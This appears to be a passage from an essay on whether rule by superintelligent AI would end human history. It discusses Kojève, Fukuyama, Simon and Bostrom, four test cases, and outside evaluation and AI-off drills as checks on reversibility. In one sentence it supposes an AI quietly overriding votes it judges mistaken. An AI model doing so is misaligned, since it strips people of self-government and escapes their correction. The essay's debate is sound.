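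Outside evaluators would also need to examine a company's strongest internal models before its researchers began to rely on them. They would need tests that still distinguished between models, which is getting harder, as METR acknowledges in the title of its November update. They would also need the right to publish their main evidence, or at least to show it to a regulator who could act on it.

Practising work without AI would be an especially useful test of whether decisions to rely on it can still be reversed. Once a year, a tax office that uses AI could switch it off for a week and have its staff collect taxes without it. If the backlog from that week grew a little every year, the office would be losing its ability to work without AI, even if the AI had never made a serious mistake. Ministers could then hire and train more people while there were still experienced staff to teach them.

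## What has to continue for human history to continue

Suppose that in 2150 historians agree on what happened after superintelligence arrived. Nobody starved, and nine billion people live long, comfortable lives. AIs run the governments, factories and laboratories, while people spend their time on family, sport, gardening and worship. One historian calls her last chapter "A New Age" and another calls his "The End of Human History". They disagree about what human history is, which philosophers were debating long before anyone expected machines to be part of the question.

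### Kojève and the end of struggle

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who taught a famous seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, thought that history is driven by people's desire for recognition, which means having others acknowledge their worth. In the simplest case, one person becomes a master by forcing another to serve him as a slave. This doesn't satisfy the master for long, because respect from someone he looks down on counts for little. The slave does the work, learns from it that he can change the world, and starts to imagine a world without masters.

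According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*, Kojève thought the conflict would end only when everyone recognised everyone else as an equal, under a single worldwide order. If there was also enough wealth for everyone, people would have nothing fundamental left to fight about. History in his sense would be over, though people would still have "art, love, play".

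Alexandre Kojève was not sure that people would still be human after history ended. He defined humans by their struggle to change themselves and the world, so without struggle only the biological species would be left. In a note to the second edition of *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, he describes "post-historical animals" who would live in safety and abundance, put up buildings as birds build nests, and give concerts "after the fashion of frogs and cicadas". They would be content, but their speech would be only signalling, like the language of bees. By 1948 he had decided that history had already ended in 1806, when Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena, and that later wars and revolutions had only spread the results.

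A trip to Japan in 1959 changed Kojève's mind about people becoming animals after history ended. Japan's nobles had lived for almost three centuries without war. They no longer fought and didn't work, but had perfected Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging. Kojève called this snobbery and meant it as praise, since "no animal can be a snob". He now thought people could stay human after history by holding themselves to difficult standards that served no further purpose.

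In his Japanese example, Kojève passes over the fact that the peace depended on keeping foreigners out. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years the shogun's government had fallen and the country was in a civil war. Kojève mistook a long pause in one place for life after history. Under a single world government, there would be no foreigners to end such a pause.

Rule by a superintelligence also fits Kojève's theory badly. In his theory, history ends because everyone has won equality. People under an AI ruler might treat each other as equals, but the ruler would not be their equal. They would also have lost work, the slave's route to freedom, because machines would do it. In Kojève's terms, this looks more like a new master who doesn't need slaves than an end to mastery.

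### Fukuyama and the end of science

Fukuyama (1989), Kojève's best-known successor, had a narrower ending in mind. In *Have we reached the end of history?*, he suggested that liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government". He meant that wars and elections would continue but nobody would find a better system. He thought liberalism had won mainly as an idea, and much of the world had yet to adopt it.

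Ten years later Fukuyama said he had been wrong, though not for the reasons his critics gave. He now thought history couldn't end while science continued, because science can change what people are. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that human nature limits which political systems can last. Socialist governments abolished private property and told people to care about mankind as much as their own families. People resisted, and the old habits came back when the governments fell. Labour camps and propaganda were too crude to change human nature, but drugs and genetic engineering might succeed, and a different nature might suit a different system. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where everyone is healthy and gets what they want but, in the usual reading, is no longer human.

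The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that moral objections would probably stop people from going much beyond gene therapy, according to *History Begins Again* in The Wilson Quarterly. So far he has been roughly right. About a quarter of a century after the book, the podcaster Joseph Walker could count only three gene-edited babies when he interviewed Fukuyama for *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*.

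Fukuyama told Walker that the argument had always been about more than genes, since any important technology changes which political systems can work. Heavy industry concentrated power, for example, and the internet has destroyed much of the shared factual knowledge that democracies rely on. He thinks the big issue with AI is whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions about other people, and he suspects they will.

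This is a good argument against Fukuyama's own 1989 thesis, but it gives less reason for hope about human history than it seems to. Science might stop, either because a superintelligence had discovered nearly everything or because a regime that wanted lock-in had banned further research. It might also continue without human scientists. If machines made every discovery and worked out which institutions suited it, history in Fukuyama's sense would continue, but people would only live with the results.

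### Simon and the new main character

Historians usually explain something new by finding what it grew out of. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, thinks this method fails for some of the futures people now imagine. An ordinary historical change happens to something that keeps its identity, as when a country gives women the vote. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018) calls a change "unprecedented" if it brings a new subject into existence, with "no past condition from which it could unfold". Machines that outthink people are one of his main examples. Human history could not simply continue into their era, because humans would no longer be its main subject.

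In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), Simon finds even the phrase "epochal transformation" misleading, because it suggests "just another stage in the gradual development of human affairs". He would presumably say the same of "a new stage of civilisation". He complains that historians "domesticate" whatever is new. When historians are told that humans have begun to alter the whole planet, they debate whether this started with steam engines 250 years ago or with hunters 11,000 years ago, and the change stops sounding urgent.

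The best case for continuity starts with AI's human origins. Engineers train AI on centuries of human writing, and companies build it for human customers. A historian could trace a superintelligence back through the chip industry to Turing's radio talk. Like a child, it would be a new subject with a well-documented past. People would also have the same languages, debts and grudges the day after it arrived as they had the day before.

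Simon limits his claim to how Western societies perceive the future, whether or not it turns out that way. He also accepts that nobody can make sense of something utterly unfamiliar, so he proposes seeing the past as a series of unprecedented changes too. But then superintelligence would be the next change in a series that people have already lived through, which is close to what most people mean by a new stage.

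One of his examples even supports the other side. He takes the campaigns to remove statues of Cecil Rhodes from universities in South Africa and Oxford as a sign that people now cut themselves off from the past, with the protesters implying that "we" are not the people who put the statues up. But students seldom campaign about statues at universities they have no connection with. The statue at their own university bothers them because it is still the same university it was when the statue went up.

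But this kind of continuity is easy to find. Even if machines killed everyone, a machine historian could trace its civilisation back to ours and document every step. So Simon is probably wrong that nobody could tell it all as one story, but he is right that the story could stop being mainly about humans partway through.

### What people would do in a solved world

Even if humans remained, they might have nothing important to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. He describes the result as a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

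Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Most earlier utopias were shallow in a similar way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, because people in them still had problems and just handled them better. Under deep redundancy, effort outside work loses its point too. A treatment would keep someone fit better than running does, and a machine would choose a bedtime story that a girl liked more than the one her father chose. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*' *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a society in which AI could do better at "almost anything we might consider doing".

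Bostrom suggests that people could still have, among other things, pleasure, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves, as they do in games. Golfers, for example, choose to hit the ball with a club when they could carry it to the hole. The tea masters Kojève described already lived partly for purposes of this kind.

Some people doubt that such a world is possible. The writer Calum Chace points out that every challenge people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. Fukuyama told Walker that human desires have no limit, since billionaires could lie in bed playing video games but still get up and work. He also thinks people get their dignity from work and would resent being paid just for existing. These are good reasons to expect people to stay restless, but weaker reasons to expect anyone to need their help, because a machine could also take on the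 billionaire's next project, however much people wanted to do the work themselves.

Some things, however, lose their point if somebody else does them. A machine can't keep your promise to visit your mother. Similarly, an AI might write better laws than a parliament, but people wouldn't have made those laws for themselves. In a solved world, collective decisions could be one of the few activities that still required humans, as long as the decisions took effect. If the AI quietly corrected every vote it thought was a mistake, politics would become another game, because votes would no longer determine how people were governed.

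### Four criteria and four cases

These writers are looking for different things when they ask whether history continues. Most of what they have in mind falls under four criteria:

- **Survival:** human history continues as long as humans exist.
- **Authorship:** it continues as long as humans together have the power to decide where their civilisation goes.
- **Openness:** it continues as long as the main features of the world's order can still change.
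- **Memory:** it continues as long as people pass on the culture they inherited and see themselves as its heirs.

It helps to try the criteria first on cases unrelated to AI, because it is tempting to pick whichever one suits one's forecast about AI.

| Case | Survival | Authorship | Openness | Memory and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers after farming | Yes as a species, though many groups died out | Humans still made the decisions, but nobody chose the outcome | Yes | Almost all lost |
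| A colonised people (Portuguese Guinea) | Yes | Lost, then regained | Yes | Kept in part |
| A religious community in a modern state (the Amish) | Yes | Over their own way of life, but hardly over the country | Yes, slowly | Strong |
| Well-kept animals (pet dogs) | Yes | None | Yes, but humans make the changes | Almost none |

Farming produced large hierarchical societies and, as Fukuyama notes, made slavery more practical. Nobody today knows the name of anyone who lived before it, and few if any of their stories survive. Hardly anyone says that one human history ended with farming and another began, though the memory criterion implies it. The social theorist Robin Fox even complained, in reply to Fukuyama, that what philosophers call history is a few thousand years arbitrarily cut off from millions.

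The foragers are also a problem for the idea that human history requires human authorship, because nobody decided that humanity should take up farming. If authorship means that people choose their direction together, most of the past doesn't count as history. It works better to require only that the decisions that produced the result, however short-sighted, were all made by humans.

Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence movement in what is now Guinea-Bissau, said that the Portuguese colonisers had taken Africans out of their own history, and he described liberation as a return to it. A colonial official could have called Portuguese rule, which lasted until the 1970s, a new stage in the country's history. Cabral's people had survived, kept their languages and lived through plenty of change, but they had lost control over the course of their society. His claim makes sense only if a people's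 history needs that control to continue.

The Amish, about 400,000 people in North America, decide in their congregations whether to allow telephones or tractors. They have little say in how the country is run. When Wisconsin prosecuted Amish parents for taking their children out of school after the eighth grade, they depended on the Supreme Court to protect them, which it did in 1972. Their history continues as a small part of a larger one that other people direct. Humans under an AI that only prevented violence might be in much the same position. One difference is that an Amish teenager can leave and join the wider society, while humans couldn't join a society of superintelligences.

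Fukuyama told Walker that his dog has the emotions of a three- or four-year-old, but that nobody would want it to vote. Pet dogs are numerous and usually well fed, and their world still changes, since breeders have created most modern breeds in the past two centuries. Dogs therefore meet the conditions of survival and openness. Yet people write the only history dogs have, and it is mostly about what people did to them. Survival and openness are therefore not enough for human history to continue, since Kojève's contented animals would have both and still not make history.

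Dogs never had a history to lose, but people under a kind AI would remember governing themselves and could argue about whether they wanted to do it again. For at least the first few generations, they would be more like a colonised people than like pets.

### Where the two labels fit together

Under all four criteria, a new stage of civilisation could begin as human history ends. The criteria differ on whether any humans would still be alive at that point.

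| What human history needs | When it ends | Could people live in the new stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The last human dies | No |
| Authorship | Humans lose the power to decide | Yes |
| Openness | The world's order becomes fixed | Yes, and it would be the last stage |
| Memory | People stop passing on their past | Yes |

Fukuyama used both labels, "a new stage" and "the end of human history", in effect when he predicted in 1999 that human history would be over and "a new, posthuman history will begin". The labels conflict only if "a new stage" means "a new stage of *human* history", in which case they conflict by definition, whatever the criterion. Anyone who offers "a new stage" as reassurance presumably means this, and has to show that the stage would be a human one.

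Openness can also end without anyone intending it. Fukuyama opposes extending human life because he thinks societies change when one generation replaces another. If he is right, people who lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's calculation, might cause a kind of lock-in just by staying alive and keeping their opinions.

### Choosing a criterion without assuming the answer

The dogs show that survival and openness aren't enough, even together, and the foragers suggest that memory isn't necessary. That leaves the weaker version of authorship, in which human decisions largely determine what happens to humans. But whenever a people has lost authorship, other humans have taken it, so we have no past case of the whole species losing it. A supporter of AI rule can fairly say that humans have always held authorship only because there was nobody else to hold it.

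The example of Guinea-Bissau suggests a better criterion, that losing authorship interrupts a people's history and ends it only if they can never get authorship back. This combines authorship with openness, and it gives sensible answers in the other cases too. If people let AIs govern but can still dismiss them, as the argument for government as a service also requires, they have entered a new stage, even if they never dismiss them. If they can't take the decisions back, their history has ended, however well they live. The two historians of 2150 could then investigate whether people could still take over the government if they wanted to, which is a factual question.

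This rule assumes that history is something people do, as well as something that happens to them. Someone who thinks of history as the record of all human lives, including their friendships and quarrels, will find the rule too narrow, and none of the four cases can prove that person wrong. But the assumption isn't about AI, and a person could hold it while welcoming rule by a machine, saying that human history had ended and that people were better off without it.

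Even the philosophers who predicted an end of history were unsure whether to welcome it. Kojève changed his mind about what would be left of humanity. Fukuyama thought the best system had won, yet wrote that the end of history would be "a very sad time", as the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History’s End?* reported. The political philosopher Harvey Mansfield, in The National Interest's *Responses to Fukuyama*, called him "quite equivocal" about whether human life would then be perfect. So people who oppose AI rule because it would end human history still have to explain why authorship is valuable. Cabral's movement fought for 11 years to regain it, which suggests that people can value it very highly, although the government it fought also treated people badly.
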